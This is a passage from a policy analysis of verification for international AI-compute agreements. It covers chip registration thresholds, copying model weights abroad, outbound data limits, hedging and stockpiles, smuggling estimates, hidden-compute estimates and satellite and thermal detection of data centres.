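To address dispersed training, verification proposals cover much smaller groups of accelerators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor quite small sites. It favours tracking chips from the factory onwards, because hidden data centres may be hard to detect. It also suggests limiting the connections out of each group of chips. In its example, 128 chips keep their fast links to one another, but their outside connection has enough bandwidth for a model's answers and too little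 for gradients. How tight that limit would have to be depends on how much low-communication training methods improve.

MIRI's proposed agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI goes further. Its original text required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is 1/6,250 of the reference cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) would also require them to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Counting memory makes sense because it limits how large a model a site can train. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes is enough for 80 billion parameters.

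MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and require five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. MIRI also argues, independently of the simulator, that somebody would probably report a secret network of this kind, because it would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians would have to visit each one. Inspectors who found one site might also find evidence of the others.

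MIRI wanted limits that ordinary people would never exceed by accident, and no normal home computer comes near 1,280 gigabytes. But universities, hospitals and small companies could easily exceed them. A single server with eight B200s has almost 1,600 gigabytes and exceeds both limits, so its owner would have to register it and accept monitoring of its use. As accelerators improve, a fixed limit would apply to smaller and smaller purchases.

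An exposure agreement could require less of these owners, because it needs to establish where accelerators are but doesn't restrict what they compute. Registration and an occasional visit might be enough. A threshold of 200 H100-equivalents would exempt most small users but cover any site with enough memory to train a trillion-parameter model by itself. It would also exempt smaller sites that could train smaller models or produce attempts for reinforcement learning, so negotiators would have to decide how much of that work they could tolerate without monitoring.

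## Copying model weights abroad

A state can put a finished model beyond attack by copying its weights to another country, without moving any accelerators. The weights are a file that can be sent in minutes, which makes this by far the fastest route. But running the copy still requires accelerators, and improving it can take far more compute than running it.

### How long a copy takes

A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a two-terabyte file. Like the update of the same size in the earlier training example, it would take 160 seconds to send at 100 Gbps, or about 27 minutes at 10 Gbps. Some published models are close to this size. DeepSeek reports 1.6 trillion parameters for V4 Pro, and *Kimi K3*, the model card for another Chinese model, lists 2.8 trillion. Elon Musk has put Grok 5 at 6 trillion, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in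 2026*. At one byte per parameter, a model that size would take eight minutes to send at 100 Gbps.

These times assume that the sender can use the line's full capacity and that the storage at both ends can keep up. Encrypting the file and checking the copy would add perhaps a few hours. Getting permission could take longer, because private companies own most of the leading American and Chinese models, and a government would need their cooperation or a legal order. After that, a cautious guess for the whole job is a day or two. Most writing about moving weights concerns theft, where an intruder has to get past the owner's defences, but here the owner makes the copy and can switch those defences off.

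Carrying the file abroad on a storage drive would take hours or a day instead of minutes, though drives compare better for larger amounts of data. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, equal in size to 40 copies of the two-terabyte model. If the journey took 24 hours, the data travelled at an average of 7.4 Gbps, slightly slower than a good business internet line. The engineers later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, according to the same report as quoted on Slashdot. Malaysia was still checking the story in June 2025, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

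### Accelerators needed to run it

To run the model at a useful speed, a site has to hold all the weights in accelerator memory. Two terabytes of weights would fill 25 H100s, but the site would need 32 in practice because the chips come in servers of eight. Newer chips hold more. *FastKernels* (2026) gives 141 gigabytes for an H200, so two servers would be enough. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes, according to SemiAnalysis, so eight could hold the weights with about 300 gigabytes to spare.

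One copy of the model in memory can serve many agents at once, where an agent is a running instance of the model with its own task. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 30 tokens (word fragments) a second, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. The true gap between the two chips is probably smaller, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 set-up itself, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 set-up and warns that it may have more room for improvement.

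The table below applies those results to the two-trillion-parameter model, assuming it needs a quarter more accelerators than DeepSeek V4 Pro, in line with its size. The power numbers include cooling and are based on the earlier figures for GB200 and H100 equipment. All the numbers are rough estimates.

| Use | GB300s | Power | H200s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one copy in memory | 8 | 20 kW | 16 | 25 kW |
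| Run 10,000 agents | 220 | 0.6 MW | 8,900 | 13–15 MW |
| Run 100,000 agents | 2,200 | 6 MW | 89,000 | 130–145 MW |

A workforce of 100,000 agents would need almost the whole reference cluster if it ran on older chips, but only about 30 racks, or three lorry loads, if it ran on GB300s. A model that used more parameters per token would need more hardware. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion per token, about twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

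An agent's output can be compared only roughly with a human researcher's. At 30 tokens a second, an agent that never had to wait would produce about 2.6 million tokens a day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5 needed between 0.8 million and 8 million tokens to match a person's eight-hour day on a set of software tasks. By that measure, one agent does the work of between a third of a person and three people on tasks the model can do. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier labs at around 10,000, so just over three racks of GB300s could run about as many agents as those labs have employees.

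Epoch AI's own calculation, from October 2025, gives a similar answer by a different method. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models could support about 7 million digital workers. At that ratio, 100,000 workers would need about 6,900 H100-equivalents, compared with about 5,500 for the 2,200 GB300s if each counts as 2.5, like a GB200. The similarity is partly luck, because Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the number of workers runs from 400,000 to around 300 million.

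The hardware requirement is also falling. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that its Vera Rubin system handles 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300. NVIDIA was measuring its own product, but even a much smaller gain would cut the power needed to run 100,000 agents to about a megawatt.

### What it takes to improve it

To resume training exactly where it stopped, developers also need the optimizer state, which records recent changes to each weight and is used to calculate the next ones. At the 16 bytes per parameter mentioned earlier, the full training state comes to as much as 32 terabytes, which would take 43 minutes to send at 100 Gbps and seven hours at 10 Gbps. The training data might add 80 terabytes, as in the Malaysian case. All of this can be copied quickly, but staff and code that depends on a company's internal tools are harder to move. AI agents could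 do some of the work of adapting the code.

Compute is the bigger obstacle. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that, when training a DeepSeek model, each GB300 performs 1,233 trillion operations a second and each H100 performs 368 trillion. At those speeds, the reference cluster could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. The 2,200 GB300s would need nearly six years, even if they ran no agents in the meantime.

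But a state that already has a good model can train it further instead of starting again. Developers routinely improve finished models this way. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored 3.5 points higher than K3 on *JFinBench* (2026), though that is one narrow test, based on Japanese financial certification exams. If a round of further training took 1 per cent of Grok 4's compute, the small site could do it in three weeks. The optimizer state also matters less here, since developers can often begin such a round without it.

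### Why a strike can't recall the copy

Destroying the data centre where a state trained a model doesn't destroy copies of the weights in other countries. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer could also move training to other facilities after a strike. An exposure agreement can't ensure that a strike eliminates a finished model, but it can still protect rivals against future training and large-scale use, because both need a lot of hardware.

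*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a 2026 simulation of strikes on compute, estimates that they would delay a determined state in training a model of a given power by roughly one to five years, and by at most three if they came in the last year before superintelligence. A state that had already trained that model and kept a copy abroad would still have it, so the attack would delay only the successor. The state might also catch up faster by using the copy to run AI agents that work on better algorithms while builders replace the hardware.

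For most of AI's history, copying model weights abroad would have been a minor problem, because progress came from the people and machines that made the models. As models do more of the research, copying the weights also copies much of the research staff. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, in defence of the MAIM paper, proposes a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, arguing that such a project would take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. But 5,000 agents would need only about 110 GB300s, or two racks, and rivals would have little chance of noticing a project that small from its hardware alone.

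They might have a better chance if the agents needed large experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that a leading company at the end of 2027 would run about a million superintelligent copies on 6 per cent of its compute and use 35 per cent for their experiments. If the same ratio applied to the 100,000 agents, the state would need about 37,000 H100-equivalents for both, over a third of the reference cluster. A site that large would be much more visible. Whether a surviving copy is a nuisance or a serious threat depends largely on how far agents could get with small experiments, which is unknown.

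### Who could host the copy

Suitable hardware is common. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the top laboratories. Epoch AI now puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents, and running 100,000 agents on GB300s would take about 0.03 per cent of that. If the state could rent the capacity, it might have the agents working within days or weeks. If it had to fit out ready space, it would more likely take one to three months, though a hidden stock of accelerators could shorten that.

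An allied government is the obvious host, and it could offer power, guards and some air defence. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that even close allies may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. It also warns that a host gains leverage over a country that depends on its data centres. That concern applies less to model weights, because the owner can send the file elsewhere within hours. But the owner couldn't be sure that the host hadn't kept a copy.

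Attacking a foreign site holding the weights would mean attacking a third country. That should make a rival hesitate, but it didn't stop Iran in March 2026. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted Amazon's site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. A country that hosted another power's most important model would have to expect similar attacks from that power's rivals.

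Storing copies in commercial clouds spreads the military risk among many customers and countries but gives the owner less control. Shah and Feldman (2026) report in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres rent space to several companies at once. American and Chinese firms can have equipment in the same building, and landlords rarely say who the other tenants are. A rival might be reluctant to bomb a building full of other customers' servers, some of which could belong to its own companies. But it might not need to, because another tenant or a technician with regular access could tamper with the equipment or steal the weights. The reply to Wildeford and Delaney counts stealing weights as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states.

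A state-owned site abroad, such as a data hall on a military base, would keep the neighbours out, but the owner would still need the host country's consent and, usually, its electricity. The base would offer little more protection from bombing than a site at home, because bombing either is an attack on the same state. The main advantage would be distance from the exposed sites, and that advantage would last only until the rival found the data hall or demanded to inspect it.

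### Limits on outgoing data, registers and inspection

An exposure agreement that covers only machines wouldn't forbid any of this. Negotiators could add a limit on how fast data may leave a declared site. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes a similar limit, which the company built to guard against theft. It restricts outgoing traffic so that a set of weights takes a long time to leave, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing.

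Limiting a site's outgoing data to about 6 megabits per second would make copying two terabytes take 30 days. That limit might be tolerable at a site that only trains models. A site serving the public needs more. Sending a million users 30 tokens of text a second each would take roughly 1 gigabit per second, enough to copy the whole file in under five hours. A government could also lift a limit that its own companies run, so a rival would want equipment it trusted on every outgoing line, as well as searches for storage drives at the door.

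Such a limit does not protect against backups made before the agreement. Companies have good reasons to keep copies in several places. After the Gulf strikes, for example, copies elsewhere let Amazon's customers resume work. A state could list its backups and delete them in front of inspectors, but nobody could prove that no other copy exists. The limit would still protect against copies of models trained later, and that protection should become more valuable as the old backups fall behind newer models, provided their owner doesn't improve them in the meantime.

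A register of compute at possible destinations is more promising, because a copy can't run without hardware. It would need the cooperation of many countries that have no stake in the agreement, including hosts that earn money from foreign tenants. The threshold for registering a site would also have to be low. A threshold of 200 H100-equivalents might be adequate against secret training of very large models, but an unregistered site could still hold 80 GB300s and run about 3,700 agents. MIRI's proposed threshold of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory would cover any site with enough of that memory to hold the full two-terabyte file, though it would have to fall as developers learned to compress models further.

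Inspectors could check that registered accelerators were where their owners said they were. To find out which model the accelerators ran, inspectors would need access to the software, which commercial hosts would resist because it could expose other customers' data. Declared sites could accept such checks as a condition of the agreement, but a cloud company in a third country would not be bound by it.

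## Preparations that shorten breakout before any open violation

Much of the work counted in the preceding estimates breaks no obvious rule. A state can put up a building, connect it to a power station and leave it empty without breaking a promise about AI data centres. Strategists call this hedging, which means taking steps that are lawful, or at least ambiguous, and that make a later breakout quicker.

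The idea of hedging comes from nuclear policy, where a hedging state goes without a bomb but keeps the means to build one fairly soon. This can give the state time, but it can also frighten rivals into attacking early. Japan, the usual example, has enrichment and reprocessing technology and tonnes of separated plutonium, but it has no weapons programme and international inspectors watch its plants. Few governments treat that as a threat. Iran also stopped short of a bomb, but its rivals trusted it much less, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

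A party to an exposure agreement could hedge by doing some of the work of a breakout before its first violation, when rivals have little to object to. If it already had a hall with power and cooling, a breakout that would otherwise take more than a year could take one to three months, and rivals would have to notice, decide and act within that time.

### What a state could get ready

The savings below come from the earlier estimates for the reference cluster.

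| Preparation | What it removes from a later breakout | Ordinary reason to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare building with power and cooling | Construction and the wait for electricity, usually more than a year | Room to grow, or a project that lost its customers |
| Existing tunnel or bunker | Digging and lining, 7 to 9 months | Storage, civil defence |
| Stored transformers, chillers and modules | Delivery times, two years or more for a large transformer | Spares for the grid and for other data centres |
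| Military site with its own generators | The queue for a grid connection, and most outside visitors | Keeping a base running through a blackout |
| Rehearsed move | Some of the mistakes in a five-to-eight-week move | Companies replace and relocate racks anyway |
| Stockpiled accelerators | The need to empty a declared site | Insurance against shortages or export controls |

Spare buildings save the most time and are the easiest to explain. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, authorities in two regions of western China approved 39 data centres for about 115,000 H100-generation chips, which American rules barred Nvidia from selling there. One state-owned site in Xinjiang would hold 70 per cent of the capacity. If the chips never arrive, China could be left with empty halls that have room for more than a reference cluster,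 although some approved halls may be unfinished or lack power.

The builders probably weren't thinking about breakout. China has promoted data centres as national policy for years, and construction continued even as demand for AI compute slowed. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (Strider and SCSP, 2025) counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced in China, and linked 88 of the 856 organisations involved to the armed forces, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. Strider sells intelligence about such links, so it has a reason to look hard for them. Even if every link is real, the count shows that many ordinary projects have some military connection, so a connection is a poor sign of hedging.

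Equipment is more revealing in combination. Any electricity company might keep spare transformers, but a warehouse that also held 80 large chillers, enough for the reference cluster, would be much harder to explain. A base has good reason to make its own electricity, but 150 megawatts of generators would raise suspicion because it is more than most bases would plausibly need. A state could avoid that problem by dividing the cluster among several bases, though the links between them would be slower.

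Rehearsing the move probably saves the least time, perhaps a week or two, because a company that has moved one hall of racks already knows most of what it would learn from a rehearsal. Rehearsal mainly makes the move more reliable, since a state that has practised is less likely to find halfway through that the cooling connectors don't fit.

### The Beijing command complex

Military construction is the hardest of these preparations to judge from outside. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a huge complex south-west of Beijing. Intelligence analysts nicknamed it "Beijing Military City", and construction had begun in mid-2024, according to Asia Times. About 100 cranes were working on underground structures connected by tunnels, as Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* also reported. Signs forbade drones and photographs,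 but no military presence was visible. A former American intelligence official, quoted in the forum thread *Beijing Military City*, thought it would replace an older bunker complex as China's main wartime command post.

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could also contain a data centre for training human-level AI. The site covers about 1,500 acres, its official purpose would justify any amount of security, and a nearby lake could provide cooling. Webster adds that a single large campus is better for training than scattered ones.

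Webster also says that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, but that a government running a secret programme would try to hide the evidence. The same is true of any guarded building in China. The features Webster lists would suit a command bunker just as well, so they hardly favour one explanation over the other. Improvements in low-communication training have also weakened the argument for a single campus. The complex could hold AI compute, but nobody outside has shown that it does.

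Inspectors could settle the question, but no government is likely to let a rival inspect its wartime command post. The United States also has buried command centres, including Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, so both parties would probably ask to exempt such sites from inspection. Each would then have several large, powered and well-protected sites that the other could not check.

### Stockpiled accelerators

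Huawei's preparations for American export controls are the clearest case of a large AI stockpile. Before the controls took effect, the company stored a year's supply of memory chips and more than two million dies, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. The dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing in Huawei's accelerators, came from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* credits this "die bank" with sustaining Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025.

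Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators uses two dies and equals about 0.77 H100-equivalents, based on figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. If every die had worked, the stockpiled dies would have been enough for more than seven reference clusters. Huawei had a commercial reason to stockpile them, because it expected to lose its supplier, and it succeeded. A government that wanted a reserve for breakout could build up the same stock and give the same reason.

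Stored accelerators lose value quickly. If performance per watt keeps improving by 1.6 times a year, a chip stored for three years needs about four times as much electricity as a new one to do the same work. A stock of 100,000 H100s would also tie up a few billion dollars. A state could avoid some of this waste by regularly moving older chips into ordinary use and replacing them with new ones, but these movements would give rivals more chances to notice the stock.

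The basic promise also may not cover a stockpile, because boxed accelerators in a warehouse aren't obviously an AI site. If the warehouse is inside a mountain, the state has put them out of reach before breaking any rule. Installing them somewhere with power would still take at least another month, even if the space were ready. Rivals watching lorries at the declared sites would see nothing unusual, because those sites would still be full.

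### Smuggling past American export controls

The best numbers on AI chips missing from official counts are for smuggled chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Industry sources told Gregory Allen, who testified to a US House committee in 2025, that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024, a few months after the United States tightened the rules.

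Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the compute physically in China and 3 per cent of the world's. It equals six to seven reference clusters.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first collected indictments and news reports about chips that left lawful supply chains outside China. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up nine-tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has publicly accounted for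 the other 50,000.

Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected, based partly on the similar share of tax evasion that investigators catch. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second method starts with sellers inside China. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for the number of chips each might handle a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, which gave 700,000. The two results are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if the methods didn't share some of the same news reports.

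Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk puts the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case broke. That one prosecution changed the estimate by 72,000, most of a reference cluster, which suggests that people outside the trade know little about its size.

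C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for individual transactions. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. If the chips in those shipments cost about as much each as the universities paid, the total is around 500 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000, nearly a thousand times as many. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, and they come from a narrow selection of records, so they are much better evidence of the routes than of the volume.

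### What smuggling shows about hiding chips

Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of accelerators across borders despite export controls. This is weaker evidence that a state could hide them from inspectors, because the hard part for smugglers was getting the chips out of lawful supply chains. Most of the Chinese sellers whom reporters interviewed used several distributors and foreign shell companies, according to CNAS (2025), an American think tank. Once the chips had left those supply chains, their owners had much less reason to hide them, since selling them is legal inside China. Dealers there advertise for customers, which is how journalists found them.

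American enforcement has also been fairly weak. According to FDD (2026), a think tank that favours tighter controls, new Commerce Department guidance let firms that had bought restricted chips without a licence keep running them until further notice, and did not add any requirement for chipmakers to check where their orders ended up. An exposure agreement with inspectors at the destination would be much harder to evade than these export controls.

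The smuggled chips are also scattered. Some dealers handled only dozens a month, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster made from them. A state would have to gather and connect the chips before using them for frontier training, and inspectors might notice the resulting site even if they had missed every delivery.

But a government leaving an agreement would have advantages that smugglers lack, because it controls its own customs officers and police. China could also divert accelerators from its own factories without moving them across a border, and smuggling figures don't include that route.

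An agreement would depend on a count of existing chips, because inspectors can tell that chips are missing only if they know how many there should be. The top and bottom of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips in China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 13 reference clusters. If China declared any number in that range, American officials couldn't refute it from export records. A physical count works much better when there is a reliable import figure to compare it with, as there was for Megaspeed. Even then, the count revealed a shortage but not where the chips had gone.

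### The AI Futures Project's estimate of hidden compute

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much compute a determined state could keep out of such a count. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development and monitor nearly all AI compute. The plan would also leave data centres open to attack, which is a version of exposure.

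Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two governments would trace chips. They would first take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories can make them. They would then locate existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and investigators would trace the rest through the sales records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Finally, the governments would move the chips to licensed sites with foreign auditors. According to Alexander, the project expects to account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way and assumes that a rival has hidden the remaining 1.5 per cent.

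The project's more detailed analysis of covert projects considers a Chinese diversion effort that begins a year before the deal. If both the Chinese effort and American enforcement are competent, the 80 per cent range for what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal. American officials might still have strong suspicions, so the estimate includes chips that are only partly hidden.

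In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The project's median was 1.5 million. Applied to today's roughly 20 million, the same percentages give 20,000 to 280,000, or from a fifth of a reference cluster to almost three clusters.

Those percentages may be optimistic. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have already brought 3 per cent of the world's compute into China. Excluding the 282,000 H100-equivalents in known cases leaves about 1.7 per cent, which is still above the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The comparison is loose, because smugglers had more than a year and tracing under a deal would find some of what journalists missed. But the lower range clearly depends on the United States enforcing its rules much better than it has so far.

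The project doesn't expect a small hidden share of compute to be dangerous at once. Alexander says it would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. A commenter writing from the project's side under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, and that monitoring would make it hard to use the best lawful models for secret research. The commenter estimates a roughly 10 per cent chance that the covert project would produce an AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

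Those odds don't apply to an agreement that only requires compute to stay exposed, because each state could still run any AI research it liked at its declared sites. The hidden project could then use the state's best models and newest methods from the first day. Rivals would also keep training at full scale, so 1 per cent of the world's compute might give its owner little advantage in ordinary times. The hidden compute would matter most after a strike. If two powers destroyed each other's exposed data centres, the one with 200,000 H100-equivalents in a tunnel might have the largest working cluster left in either country. A state that expected to come out ahead would have less reason to fear such an exchange.

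Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts Plan A's accounting because the parties would still have to trust each other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the people who run it. Plan A allows about three years to go from prototypes to near-total accounting, but its own assessment lists core work on physical inspection as not started or behind schedule. The wide range of estimates for smuggled chips supports Friedman's point about declarations. A low estimate of hidden compute is unreliable if nobody can establish the total.

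A different criticism applies even if no state hides any chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, argues that a long pause lets states accumulate lawful compute and published techniques that they have agreed not to use. A defector could switch to those techniques almost immediately, and Davidson thinks a secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week, far faster than most of the projections Hendrycks and Khoja cite. Plan A's defenders answer that the compute would be open to attack, which is also the logic of an exposure agreement. This defense works only if a rival can find out what the compute is being used for and disable it before the project finishes. If Davidson's estimate is right, a state could break out from a fully declared site without moving any chips.

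## Electric power and waste heat as signs of hidden compute

Accelerators in storage draw no power and give off no heat, but running ones are hard to hide. They draw electricity day and night and turn nearly all of it into heat, because a chip does no mechanical work and makes no product that could store the energy. More efficient chips need less power for the same computation, but they turn just as large a share of it into heat. The reference cluster would therefore give off nearly all of its 150 megawatts as heat for as long as it trained.

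Rivals can check a known site fairly well by its power use and waste heat. Finding an undeclared site is much harder, and proving from outside that a large industrial power load comes from AI may be impossible.

### From the power station to the surroundings

If the power comes from the grid, the generators may be hundreds of kilometres away. If the site generates its own power, analysts can look for gas turbines, whose exhaust stacks look like rows of circles from above. A gas plant big enough for the reference cluster would burn about 900,000 cubic metres of gas a day, so it would need a pipeline. On-site generation would keep the cluster out of the electricity company's records, but the plant's waste heat would more than double the heat the site gives off.

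A substation lowers the voltage of grid power before it reaches the building. American substations are usually open grey yards of transformers and metal frames. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Chinese ones often stand inside a plain rectangular building, with only the cables showing. The electricity company can measure the site's load. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a computing site's load as high, continuous and flat, whereas most commercial buildings use much more power at some hours than at others.

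Satellites cannot photograph the accelerators once the building has a roof. The cooling equipment is the most useful sign, because a modern AI data centre produces so much heat that the equipment usually extends onto the roof or the ground outside. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories.

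The heat ends up in air or water. Evaporative cooling towers would use about 5,300 tonnes of water a day, which a water company would notice. River cooling consumes far less water but warms the river. After the outflow mixed in, a river carrying 100 cubic metres a second would be about 0.4°C warmer, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The water at the outlet, however, might be 10°C warmer.

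| Stage | Visible from orbit | In records | To an inspector on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Turbine stacks | Gas deliveries, air-quality permits | Number and size of generators |
| Substation | Transformers and power lines, unless roofed | Grid connection, metered load | Rated capacity |
| Accelerators | Nothing | Chip sales and imports | Type and number |
| Cooling | Towers, chillers and fans | Orders for equipment, building permits | Water flow and temperature |
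| Surroundings | Warm surfaces, vapour, warm water | Water use | Temperature of the outflow |

Many of these records are public in the United States. For example, an air-quality permit for diesel generators lists their number and capacity. A government hiding a site is unlikely to publish its permits, but it may have to buy transformers or chillers from foreign companies, whose order records it doesn't control.

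### Two known sites from above

The Federation of American Scientists tested what daylight satellite images can show at two sites. For Khazna's planned 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman, it combined sharp commercial images from Google Earth with free ones from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose pixels are ten metres across. An image from 3 May 2024 showed two fenced construction yards, more than five months before Khazna announced the project. A Sentinel-2 image from 14 October, the day before the announcement, showed the outline of the site and a dark line that turned out to be the start of a road. By around August 2025, the steel frame was nearly complete.

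Khazna now expects to finish the first phase in December 2026, more than two and a half years after the May image was taken. But nothing in the image identified a data centre. The plot was next to a housing development, and an analyst who didn't know Khazna's plans could easily have taken the yards for more housing. Builders usually install substations and cooling units near the end, after the roof and outer walls, so a rival who waited to see this equipment might have only a few months' warning.

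In an image of Colossus 1 taken on 19 October 2025, when the site was already running, the Federation identified the main hall, three substations, gas turbines, backup generators, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. One substation was about the same size as another that the local utility had labelled as 150 megawatts, so the Federation inferred a similar capacity, which matched the utility's published plans.

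Photographs taken from an aeroplane had already exposed a breach of the rules at this site by April 2025. They showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI's permits covered only 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and the October satellite image showed 12. However, a state couldn't count on being able to fly an aeroplane over a rival's territory.

The amount of cooling equipment also roughly indicates how much power a site can use. Epoch AI counts the units, measures their fans and compares them with manufacturers' specifications. It thinks its estimates of power for computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. For Colossus 1, the method gave a total of 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published capacity was 300 megawatts. Misidentifying the equipment can produce large errors. When Epoch AI treated the air-cooled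 condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, it got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Power is a poor guide to a site's compute because chips differ so much in compute per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that data centre at 237 megawatts for its computing equipment and about 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 119 megawatts per reference cluster. It projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, or 44 megawatts per reference cluster. A rival who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong chips could misjudge the compute by a factor of nearly three.

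### What thermal images add

Daylight images show a site's potential capacity, and thermal images can show whether it is running. At full power, Ajman's 100 megawatts over 100,000 square metres would release about 1,000 watts of heat per square metre. That is as much as strong midday sunshine, and it would continue all night.

Friedland (2025) presented a thermal image of a known data centre in Atlanta from the American satellite Landsat 8. Landsat's thermal pixels are about 100 metres across, so the whole Ajman site would cover only ten of them. The London company SatVu offers 3.5-metre pixels, sharp enough to separate the hot parts of a site. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes SatVu's picture of a 700-megawatt bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which has nearly five times the power of the reference cluster. The picture came from SatVu's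 first satellite, whose camera later failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. The company launched HotSat-2 in March 2026.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that thermal images often reveal a data centre starting up days or weeks before any announcement. This is plausible for known sites, though SatVu has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the images. Images of a few known sites can't establish how often a thermal search would find a hidden data centre or mistake something else for one. Thermal cameras also record surface temperatures, while much of a cooling tower's heat leaves in moist air that is only moderately warm. The images are therefore more useful for detecting changes at a site than for measuring its power use.

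For an exposure agreement, thermal images might be most useful at the declared sites. If a state removed its accelerators from one, the cooling equipment would release much less heat and the site would soon look colder. A site that stays warm is weaker evidence that the accelerators are still there, because other equipment also turns electricity into heat.

Waste heat is a late sign of a new hidden site. In the earlier schedule for underground halls, it would appear five months after the accelerators could be inside, so a rival who waited for it would miss the protection deadline.

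### Finding a site that nobody has declared

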